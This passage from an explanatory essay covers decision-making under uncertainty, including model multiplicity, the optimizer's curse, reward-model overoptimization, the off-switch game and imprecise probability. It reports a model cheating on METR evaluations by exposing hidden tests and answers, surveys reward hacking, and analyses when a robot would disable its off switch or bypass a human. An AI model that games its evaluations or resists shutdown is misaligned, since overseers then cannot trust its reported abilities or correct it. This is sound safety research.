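A machine-learning system can have the same problem in its own parameters, the numbers it adjusts during training. Developers usually judge a trained model by its accuracy on a test set of examples held back from the training data. If many different models would score equally well, the test does not determine which one to use, and which one training produces is more or less an accident.

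D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, and introduced it with a simple epidemic model in which early case numbers show how fast an infection is growing but not why. If case numbers grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, each infected person might infect 0.3 others a day and stay infectious for an average of ten days, or infect 1.2 others a day and stay infectious for an average of one day. Both produce the same early curve. In the standard model, if nothing interrupts the spread, the ten-day infection eventually reaches about 94% of the population and the one-day infection about 31%. Finding out how long patients stay infectious would distinguish the two, but counting early cases more carefully would not.

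The researchers then trained image classifiers 50 times with the same data and method, changing only the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. The classifiers had almost identical accuracy on the standard test. Their accuracy varied many times more on stress tests, which used images altered in ways the training data did not cover, such as pixelation. Models that detect eye disease in photographs showed a similar pattern when the researchers tested them on pictures from a type of camera not used in the training data.

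Those models are long out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on their quality. A test set that resembles the training data can't distinguish between models that differ only on other kinds of data. The stress tests revealed those differences because they used other kinds of data.

#### Equal accuracy, different people

Equally accurate models can also give different predictions for individuals in the ordinary test set. Suppose two models each predict correctly whether 900 of 1,000 loan applicants will repay. If 50 of each model's 100 errors involve the same applicants, the models give different predictions for 100 applicants, and each is correct for 50 of them. Accuracy gives the bank no reason to prefer either model, but the bank's choice decides whether those 100 people get a loan. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

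*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai et al., 2025) derives the probability that an individual's prediction would change among equally good models, which could help identify the people whose results are most arbitrary. The problem also affects language models trained further to make predictions from tables of data. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman et al., 2025) proposes estimating how stable a prediction is by checking how the model responds to slightly different inputs, which avoids having to train many versions of the model.

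Disagreement between models can help show where their predictions need correcting. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad and colleagues tested a procedure that finds groups of people on whom two models disagree and compares the predictions with what happened. If one model gives each of 100 applicants a 70% chance of repaying and the other gives each a 30% chance, they can't both be right about the group. If 60 repay, the first model is off by 10 percentage points and the second by 30, so the procedure raises the second model's predictions for that group. It repeats this until the models largely agree.

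Even when models agree on a group's repayment rate, that rate does not determine each person's chance of repaying. A rate of 60% fits 100 people who each have a 60% chance, but it also fits a group in which 60 people were certain to repay and 40 were certain not to. Models may also agree because they share a flaw. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain and colleagues argue that equally good models can all rate some qualified people as risky, because the data they learn from contain the same biases. A rejection may therefore be poorly supported even if every model agrees on it.

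### Three time horizons for one model

The way testers score a model can also leave its measured ability under-determined. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives the model software tasks of different lengths and estimates the time horizon from the model's successes and failures.

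GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, at a higher detected rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it was supposed to pass without seeing. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR therefore had to decide how to score these attempts, and the result depended almost entirely on the decision:

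| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Like the council with its 200 unanswered survey letters, METR is missing information. METR knows that the model cheated on a task, but not whether it would have solved the task honestly. An estimate of honest ability that counts every cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model never would have, and one that counts every such attempt as a success assumes that it always would have. Discarding the attempts assumes that the remaining tasks are a fair guide to the ones on which it cheated. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which is why the interval reaches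 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

The interval of 5 to 40 hours for the standard result covers only the uncertainty that remains once METR has chosen a scoring rule, and it doesn't include the other two estimates. Running the same tasks again would narrow the interval without showing which rule gives the right answer. Closing the loopholes and repeating the affected tasks would be more informative. Rewording the instructions might also help, since METR thinks that prompts and task wording influence how often models cheat.

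METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. It still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous, and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. Using different evidence was sensible, though the scores came from OpenAI, which developed the model.

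## Acting on an estimate as if it were exact

An AI system that acts has to choose one action, even if its evidence is consistent with several values. Many systems plan as though their best estimate were the true value. In some problems this leads to the same action as fully accounting for the uncertainty, but in others it is dangerous.

### When the estimate alone is enough

Suppose a current will push a ship sideways by an unknown distance. The autopilot expects a push of 3 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and it can steer c metres the other way to compensate. If the cost of a miss is the square of its distance, then:

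average cost = (c − 3)² + 2²

The second term is the variance of the push, and no choice of c changes it. The best correction is therefore 3 metres, the same as if the push were known exactly. With a standard deviation of 20, the average cost would be far higher, but the best correction would still be 3 metres.

Herbert Simon proved in 1956 that the same can be true of plans with many steps, and Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, gave a version for the first step of such a plan. The best first action is the one a planner would choose if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean. The planner then updates the means and repeats the calculation at the next step. This result, the certainty-equivalence theorem, has three main conditions:

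- The dynamics are linear, so the next state is a fixed multiple of the current state plus a fixed multiple of the action. An action then shifts the range of possible outcomes without widening it.
- Costs are quadratic, so a miss twice as large costs four times as much, and overshooting costs the same as undershooting. This is why the ship's average cost splits into two separate terms.
- The noise is additive, meaning that random disturbances add to the outcome and are no larger or smaller for one action than for another.

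QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* includes a numerical check in which the standard deviation of the noise ranges from 0 to 3. At every noise level, the best response to a deviation is a push about 0.52 times its size in the opposite direction. Only the loss changes, and it grows with the square of the noise.

The third condition fails if the effect of the action is itself uncertain. Suppose a tank is 5 cm below its target level, and a pump raises the level at an unknown constant rate with a mean of 1 cm per minute and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm per minute. Pumping for u minutes gives an average squared error of (5 − u)² + 0.25u². This is smallest at 4 minutes, not the 5 that would be best if the rate were exactly 1 cm per minute, because pumping for longer also makes the final level more uncertain.

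The theorem also applies to the mean, so it does not justify acting on the most probable value. Suppose the push on the ship has a 60% chance of being 0 and a 40% chance of being 10. Correcting for the most probable value, 0, gives an average squared miss of 40, while correcting for the mean, 4, reduces it to 24.

#### When the model is an estimate too

Engineers often fit a model of how a machine behaves and then design its controller as though the model were exact. The theorem doesn't cover this, because an error in the model multiplies the state instead of adding to it. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) analyzed this practice for linear dynamics and quadratic costs in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*. If the model's error is small enough, the extra cost from treating the model as exact grows only with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the extra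 cost to a quarter.

A simple case shows why the error in the estimate has to be small. Suppose a deviation is multiplied by an unknown number at each step, and the controller tries to cancel it using an estimate of that number. If the estimate is off by 0.1, a tenth of the deviation remains at the next step. If it is off by more than 1, the deviation grows at every step.

| Error in the estimated multiplier | Extra cost compared with a perfect model |
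|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 426% |
| 1 or more | Grows without limit |

An earlier method uses a controller designed to tolerate errors in the model. Its guaranteed extra cost grows in proportion to the error. That guarantee is worse than the one for treating the model as exact when the error is tiny, but it holds for larger errors. Mania and colleagues conclude that allowing for model error matters when uncertainty is moderate. In the simple case, an engineer who can't rule out an error of 1 should not treat the model as exact.

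Hansen and Sargent show in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* that a planner who wants a rule that is robust to errors in the model can still use the two-step method. The planner has to change only the forecasts, and can then optimise as if they were exact.

### Lopsided costs

A navigation program has to decide whether to send a truck 3.95 metres high under a bridge. It estimates the clearance at 4.00 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.10 metres. If the program treats the estimate as exact, the truck has 5 cm to spare. But if the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 31% chance that the true clearance is less than the truck's height.

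The estimate of 4.00 metres is sound, but overestimating the clearance wrecks the truck, while underestimating it only causes a detour. Suppose a collision costs £10,000 and a detour £50. Driving under the bridge is then worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is below 50/10,000, or 0.5%. The estimate would have to be at least 4.21 metres, about 2.6 standard deviations above the truck's height.

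Better information can help more than a better rule. If someone measured the bridge with a tape accurate to 1 cm and still got 4.00 metres, the truck could safely go under it, because the truck's height would be five standard deviations below the reading.

When an error in one direction does more harm than an equal error in the other, the best plan aims to one side of the mean. Suppose a clinic's demand for a vaccine is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 doses and a standard deviation of 20, and each missing dose does nine times as much harm as each wasted one. The clinic should order enough to meet demand with a probability of 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, which is about 126 doses.

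The program should apply this margin when it makes the decision and leave the stored estimate alone. If a developer recorded the bridge as 3.74 metres high to be safe, a second program might subtract its own margin and send trucks around a bridge they could fit under.

Acting on the mean can also work badly if the mean lies far from every likely value. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* include an example with two actions, in which a quantity is nearly always −1 but occasionally very large. Its mean is zero, a value it never takes, and acting on the mean leads to nearly three times the loss of the better action.

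### The optimizer's curse

When a system picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, even if each option's estimate is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described and named this effect. Suppose ten options are all truly worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54, so someone who picks that option and expects its estimated value will get 1.54 less than expected on average.

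| Number of equal options | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

The options don't have to be equal for this to happen. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof:

1. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is truly best.
2. The truly best option's estimate equals its true value on average.
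3. That true value is at least as high as the chosen option's true value.

On average, then, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value. The gap shrinks when the options' true values are further apart, because the best option usually gets chosen without needing a lucky error. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time and the average gap is 0.54. The original paper gave the gap as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure after a reader pointed out a problem in the simulation.

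Dependence between the errors also reduces the gap. If the estimates for several oil wells rely on the same overestimate of the oil in the field, they are all too high. Choosing the highest then adds less to the error, although the shared overestimate remains.

#### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the chooser expected beforehand, known as a prior. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the adjusted value is:

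adjusted value = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

w = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

When all ten options are worth 0, the variance of the true values is zero, so the shrinkage weight w is zero and every estimate shrinks to 0. If both the true values and the errors have a variance of 1, w is one half. The highest of the ten estimates then averages 2.18, but the option with that estimate is worth only 1.09 on average.

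Halving all ten estimates can change the decision even though the same estimate remains highest. A project that costs 1.5 looks profitable when its estimated value is 2.18 but not when it is 1.09.

When some estimates are less reliable than others, shrinking can also change which option to choose. Suppose projects of a certain kind are worth 2 on average, with a variance of 3. A familiar project has an estimate of 5 and an error variance of 1, while a speculative one has an estimate of 6 and an error variance of 9. The familiar project's adjusted value is 2 + 0.75 × 3, or 4.25, and the speculative one's is 2 + 0.25 × 4, or 3. The familiar project is the better choice, although its original estimate was lower.

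Ben-Haim objects that the chooser may not know where to get the prior. He proposes instead setting a lowest acceptable value and picking the option that can withstand the largest error before falling below it. If the project must be worth at least 3, the familiar one can withstand an error of two standard deviations and the speculative one an error of only one. But if it must be worth at least 4.8, the speculative project can withstand the larger error, so part of the problem becomes how to choose the requirement.

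Shrinking estimates toward a prior can do harm if the prior is wrong. In simulations in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), shrinkage worked very well when the prior matched the true effects, but it reduced the estimates too much when the effects were larger than the prior allowed for. Retesting the chosen option on fresh data requires no prior, because the error in the new data played no part in the selection.

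### Learned values and learned rewards

The optimizer's curse can also operate inside a learning program. Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, keeps an estimate of how much future reward each action will bring. After each action, it moves that estimate towards:

reward received + discount × highest estimate among the next actions

In 2010, Hado van Hasselt traced Q-learning's tendency to overestimate to the use of the highest estimate in its update formula. The overestimate also spreads, because each estimate depends on later ones. Suppose every action's true value is zero, there are ten actions at every step, and the discount is 0.9. If every estimate kept a fresh random error with a standard deviation of 1, the estimates would settle about 14 too high. In practice, the errors usually shrink as the program gathers experience. Van Hasselt proposed keeping two sets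 of estimates from separate experience and using one to pick the action and the other to value it, though this can produce underestimates.

#### Over-optimising a reward model

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which learns from people's judgements to score answers. The score is an estimate of how people would judge an answer. Training favours the answers with the highest scores, so it also favours answers that the reward model scores too highly.

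The curse by itself only makes the scores too optimistic. The answers get worse if the very highest scores come mostly from errors. Suppose a reward model scores ordinary answers correctly, and their quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns a score of 10, although its true quality is −5. A system generates a number of answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

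| Answers generated | Average score of the one kept | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | −2.0 |

The score keeps rising as the system searches harder, while true quality rises and then falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" for the stage when true reward falls as the score rises.

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found the same rise and fall in an experiment that used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the gold standard was itself a model, so the exact curve may not hold for human judgements.

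The pattern has continued in newer systems. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, its training reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 of its answers had changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

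A reward model's error can be very specific. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Overall results can also hide the damage. *CriticHack* (2026) reports robots whose task success rate rose during training while one kind of failure became more common.

A common remedy is to penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. This is a rough form of shrinking, since the reward model's scores are least reliable for answers unlike those it learned from. *PIRA* (2025) reports that such limits often keep the model from reaching its full potential. Developers can also combine several reward models, or use ones that estimate their own uncertainty, but this does not remove errors that all the reward models share. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows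 the problem, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that each round brings a smaller gain.

### Goals that behaviour leaves open

A reward model is one way to estimate what people want. Another is to infer their goals from their behaviour, which usually fits more than one goal. A woman who buys coffee at the same café every morning might want the caffeine, a warm drink or a chat with the barista. Another hundred visits would fit all three equally well. A household robot that assumed she wanted only the caffeine might bring her caffeine tablets, which wouldn't help if she wanted the warm drink or the chat.

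Some of this ambiguity is mathematical. Mania and colleagues note that multiplying all the costs in their control problem by the same number leaves the best controller unchanged, so nobody could work out the size of the costs by watching the controller. This matters only when a system has to weigh one person's costs against another's. In a more extreme case, any behaviour would fit a person who doesn't care about anything, because every action would be equally good for them.

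People also make mistakes, which adds a second unknown. Someone who loses every game of chess may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong player who wants to lose. An observer can't tell which from the games without assuming something about the player's skill.

Goals that fit the same past behaviour can lead to different behaviour in new circumstances. If a café runs out of coffee, what a regular customer does next will show whether she came for the caffeine or the barista. QuantEcon describes the same problem in economics, where a rule that describes how people behaved under one policy can fail under another unless the economist knows what they were trying to achieve.

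A system could respond by using the average of the possible goals. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this gives exactly the same behaviour as keeping the uncertainty, provided the system can't learn more about the goal. Acting on a mean is harmless here too, but not when the system can ask about the goal or a person can object.

### The off-switch game

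In the off-switch game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human veto it by switching the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth:

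0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2

If the human knows which case is real and chooses correctly, they allow the good action and veto the bad one. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × 10, or 8. The extra 6 is the loss that the veto prevents.

If the human chooses wrongly at a rate e in both cases, deferring is worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−30) × e = 8 − 14e

Deferring beats acting as long as this is more than 2, which means an error rate below 3/7, or about 43%. A robot that is more confident has less reason to defer:

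| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Deferring is better if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 9 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Never better |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when a robot is considering an action, deferring to a human who always chooses correctly is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring, even to a human who never errs, and expects to lose something if the human ever makes mistakes.

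Overconfidence does more harm than a few wrong guesses would suggest, because it can lead a robot to act when it should defer to a human. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −30, and no action 0. The evidence supports a probability of 0.8 that the robot's action is good, but the robot puts it at 0.99, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that deferring is worth 8.9 and acting 9.6, so it acts. At the probability the evidence supports, deferring is worth 6.6 and acting only 2.

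Deferring isn't always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch because its goal is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. Designers also can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence justified were less useful, and the loss was greater when a robot had more actions to choose from.

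### Objections and replies

#### The robot's assumptions may be wrong

The argument for deferring relies on the robot being uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considered a robot whose program may contain a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) One action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants, while a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54.

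The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, because both of the values it considers, 2 and 54, are greater than 1. In 5% of cases this leads to a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the average result is negative. Giving the human a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it.

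This robot is uncertain about the human's wishes but treats the formula that turns those wishes into values as certain. No observation can correct the formula, for the same reason that no test can change a probability of 1.

Carey found that a hard-coded shutdown command makes the average positive again, at 0.9. The human orders the safe action and then a shutdown. This sequence gives 1 if the robot is working properly and 0 if it is faulty. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the shutdown button, it will take it, and the average becomes negative again.

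Checking how accurately the robot predicts people may not reveal the fault. In another of Carey's examples, a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It watches the human choose the good action every time and predicts the label perfectly, but then performs the bad action when it has to act itself.

Carey accepts that the off-switch theorems hold if the robot's program and starting beliefs are free of errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed errors in the robot's model as a subject for later work. Carey also thinks the same framework could describe a robot with a small, verified module that carries out shutdown commands, so the two positions are compatible on design. Such a module is easier to check than everything the robot believes about what humans want, but the robot must also have no reason to disable it.

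Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI system might not value learning, or might value it but not be certain that it will learn people's actual preferences. In either case, it could decline to defer to people even if its calculations were correct.

#### The robot may finish learning

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected that uncertainty about goals gives a robot only a temporary reason to defer to people. They argued that a robot that can learn from watching people will eventually have learned all it can, and will then have no further reason to let them overrule it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this argument as a reply to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed the off-switch game.

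Suppose the robot in the numerical example could find out for itself whether the action is worth +10 or −30. Acting on what it learned would be worth 8, while deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 6.6. The robot would therefore do best to disable its off switch, learn the answer and then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, because in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal.

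This robot does no harm if it has learned the human's true goal, since a result of 8 is better for the human than 6.6. But if the true goal was never among the possibilities it considered, more evidence would make it confident in whichever wrong goal fitted best, and it would resist correction as firmly as a robot with a fixed wrong goal.

A designer could have the robot assign some probability to its whole list of goals being wrong, and treat people's attempts to stop it as evidence of this. But the robot also has to judge whether those people are mistaken. If it explains every attempt as human error, that probability makes no difference. This approach therefore needs starting beliefs broad enough to include the truth and a sound model of human mistakes, and nobody has shown how to supply both for a very capable system.

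#### The robot may know things that the human doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that a robot can have a good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human if each knows something the other doesn't. In their example, an AI assistant has code to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely:

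| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which code the assistant has. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the human refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The average value over all four combinations is 1.

The pair does better if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. Older code then gives +3 or −1, and the human allows newer code only on version 2.0, where it gives +5. The average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. Bypassing the human is the best policy here even though the assistant shares the human's goals and the human makes no mistakes.

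Always deferring is still among the best policies if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. In the file example, the assistant could tell the human which type of code it has. The human would then allow only the two combinations that work, and the average would rise to 2. However, Garber and colleagues found that when an assistant can pass on only part of what it knows, communication can make it defer less.

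## Whether a single probability is itself too precise

Much of the advice so far amounts to replacing a supposed fact with a probability, but a probability is usually an estimate too. If the courier's program stops treating "the parcel is for town A" as certain but treats "there is a 60% chance that it is for town A" as exact, it may be making the same mistake about the probability.

One coin has landed heads in about 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, so you give heads a probability of 0.5. Another coin is bent, but nobody has ever tossed it and you can't tell which side it favors, so you also give heads 0.5. For a single bet the coins are equivalent. But if each now lands heads ten times in a row, your probability of heads should hardly change for the tested coin, while for the bent coin it should rise to 11/12, or about 0.92, if you started out thinking every bias equally likely. In the terms of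 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the evidence about the two coins has the same balance (which way it points) but a different weight (how much of it there is).

A Bayesian can represent this difference with exact probabilities by spreading belief over the possible biases of the bent coin, which is where the figure of 11/12 comes from. But treating every bias as equally likely implies a probability of exactly 0.1 that the coin's chance of landing heads is between 60% and 70%. Nothing you know about the coin supports 0.1 over 0.05 or 0.2.

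### The case for a set of probabilities

Some philosophers and statisticians therefore represent a belief by a set of probability assignments, an approach called imprecise probability. Each assignment is exact and is updated by Bayes' rule, and together they give a claim a range, from its lowest probability in the set to its highest. Manski's bounds on the council survey were a range of this sort.

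Elga (2010) argues against using ranges instead of single probabilities in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but gives an example that shows their appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to defend 54% over 18% or 91% as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and giving a range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest.

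Elga quotes the statistician Peter Walley, who held that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence, and the philosopher James Joyce, who called imprecise probabilities "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On this view, even unlimited memory and speed would not justify a precise probability, because the reasoner would still have only three objects from the bag as evidence.

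Sets of probabilities can also explain a common pattern of choices that no single probability fits. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the opposite. But if blue's probability ranges from 0 to 2/3, each preferred bet has better worst-case odds than its alternative. Some researchers instead attribute the choices to a habit of suspecting that whoever offers the bet has rigged the unknown part. Some experiments have also found the pattern to be rarer than people usually assume.

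### Refusing a certain gain

Elga's objection is that imprecise probabilities permit foolish choices. Suppose someone offers you two bets on tomorrow's weather, one straight after the other, and you know in advance that both are coming:

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Taking both bets wins $5 whether or not it rains. On its own, Bet A is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%. Every exact probability meets at least one of these conditions, so someone with an exact probability has no reason to turn down both bets. But if your probability of rain runs from 10% to 80%, each bet seems optional, so you could refuse both and miss a certain $5.

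One repair is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, here 45%. You would then put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Elga replies that evidence too weak to support an exact probability is also too weak to support an exact price. Another repair is to narrow the range to between 60% and 80% once you refuse Bet A, so that you then accept Bet B, but refusing a bet gives you no evidence about the weather.

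You could also keep your beliefs as they are and plan to take Bet B if you refuse Bet A. Elga objects that Bet B offers the same gains and losses whether or not Bet A came before it, so for someone who cares only about money, having refused Bet A can't make it irrational to refuse Bet B.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted that one rule escapes his argument. It is to choose the action whose expected value is best in the worst case, taking the least favourable probability in the range. Someone who follows this rule and thinks ahead will reason as follows:

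- If I refuse Bet A, I will refuse Bet B too, because it loses $7.50 on average if the chance of rain is only 10%. I end up with nothing.
- If I take Bet A, I will then take Bet B, because that replaces a possible average loss of $5 with a certain gain of $5.

So they take both. But the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga's case does not succeed.

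The problem looks manageable for a program because it can compare whole plans before the first bet, and taking both bets beats refusing both at every probability in the range. The program then has to stick to its plan. Elga thinks a perfectly rational person may have no reason to do that, but a designer who wants the $5 can build the program to do it.

### Learning that makes a belief vaguer

In 2010, the philosopher Roger White raised a different problem, known as dilation. Suppose a friend has a fair coin and knows whether a certain company made a profit in 1987. You have very little idea whether it did, and your probability that it did runs from 10% to 80%. Your friend paints over the coin, writes "profit" on one side and "no profit" on the other, and puts whichever is true on the heads side. The coin lands with "profit" facing up.

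Before the toss, your probability of heads was exactly 50%. Now you know that the coin landed heads if the company made a profit and tails if it didn't. Each member of your imaginary committee must therefore give heads the same probability they give a profit, so your probability of heads changes from 50% to a range of 10% to 80%. If "no profit" had landed facing up, the range would have been 20% to 90%. You could tell before looking that either result would make your belief about heads less precise.

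This can make information look harmful. Suppose you can bet on the coin, winning $1.20 if it landed heads and losing $1 if it landed tails. Before you look, the bet is worth 10 cents on average. After you look, its worst-case average is a loss of 78 or 56 cents, depending on which side you see, so a cautious person refuses it. That person should be willing to pay up to 10 cents not to look.

Defenders of imprecise probabilities can reply that the vagueness is appropriate, because the painted side ties the coin to a question you know little about. What you see on that side is irrelevant to heads only if the probability of a profit is exactly 0.5, and you had no grounds for that figure. The two ranges also omit how each committee member's answers after "profit" and "no profit" are linked, which the full set includes. A member who gives heads 80% after seeing "profit" would have given it 20%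 after seeing "no profit", so every member still expects heads half the time overall. A program that kept the whole set could therefore commit to the bet before looking, but one that kept only the ranges could not.

In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele explore whether changing the updating rule, or banning the sets that lead to dilation, would avoid the problem.

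Ranges are also hard to score. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting what they really believe. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a proof that no strictly proper rule exists for imprecise probabilities. Developers therefore have no score that always rewards a system for reporting its ranges honestly.

### Satellites that look safer when the data are worse

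Satellite operators face a practical version of this dispute. When tracking data suggest that a satellite will pass close to another object, the operator has to decide whether to move it. Operators usually calculate a probability of collision from the predicted positions and their errors.

Suppose two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres are predicted to meet head-on, so that the best estimate of the gap between them is zero. Let R be the combined radius and S the standard deviation of the error in that gap, in each of the two directions across the line of approach. If the errors follow a bell curve:

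probability of collision = 1 − exp(−R² ÷ 2S²)

The calculated probability of collision is 0.39 with an error of 10 metres and 0.00005 with an error of 1,000 metres. Worse data therefore make the encounter look much safer, an effect engineers call probability dilution. The objects collide only if the true gap lies inside a disc with a radius of 10 metres. Multiplying the error by ten spreads the probability over a hundred times the area, which leaves about a hundredth as much inside the disc.

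If the best estimate is a near miss, the probability of a collision rises and then falls as the error grows. For a predicted gap of 50 metres between the same objects, the probability is 0.002 with an error of 16 metres, 0.015 with 35 metres, 0.001 with 200 metres and 0.00002 with 1,600 metres.

Operators typically move a satellite when the probability reaches 1 in 10,000, according to Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*. A head-on prediction gives the highest probability possible for a given error, so once the error passes about 700 metres, nothing in the tracking data can reach that threshold for these two objects. At smaller errors, noise can still hide a real collision by making the predicted gap too large. The chance that a real head-on collision reaches the threshold is about 1 − (threshold ÷ highest possible probability):

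| Error in the gap (metres) | Highest possible probability | Chance that a real head-on collision reaches 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 98% |
| 200 | 0.0012 | 92% |
| 500 | 0.0002 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0% |

In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) did this calculation for a higher threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, above which a NASA group treated an encounter as high risk. The chance of a warning was 91.2% when the error was ten times the combined radius, 64.8% when it was twenty times, and zero when it was more than about 34 times. Errors of hundreds of metres are normal, and they can reach kilometres more than a week before the encounter.

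### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues blame the basic rule that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1. Poor data can't justify much belief in a collision, so under this rule all the remaining belief goes to safety. With an error ten times the combined radius, an operator will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide.

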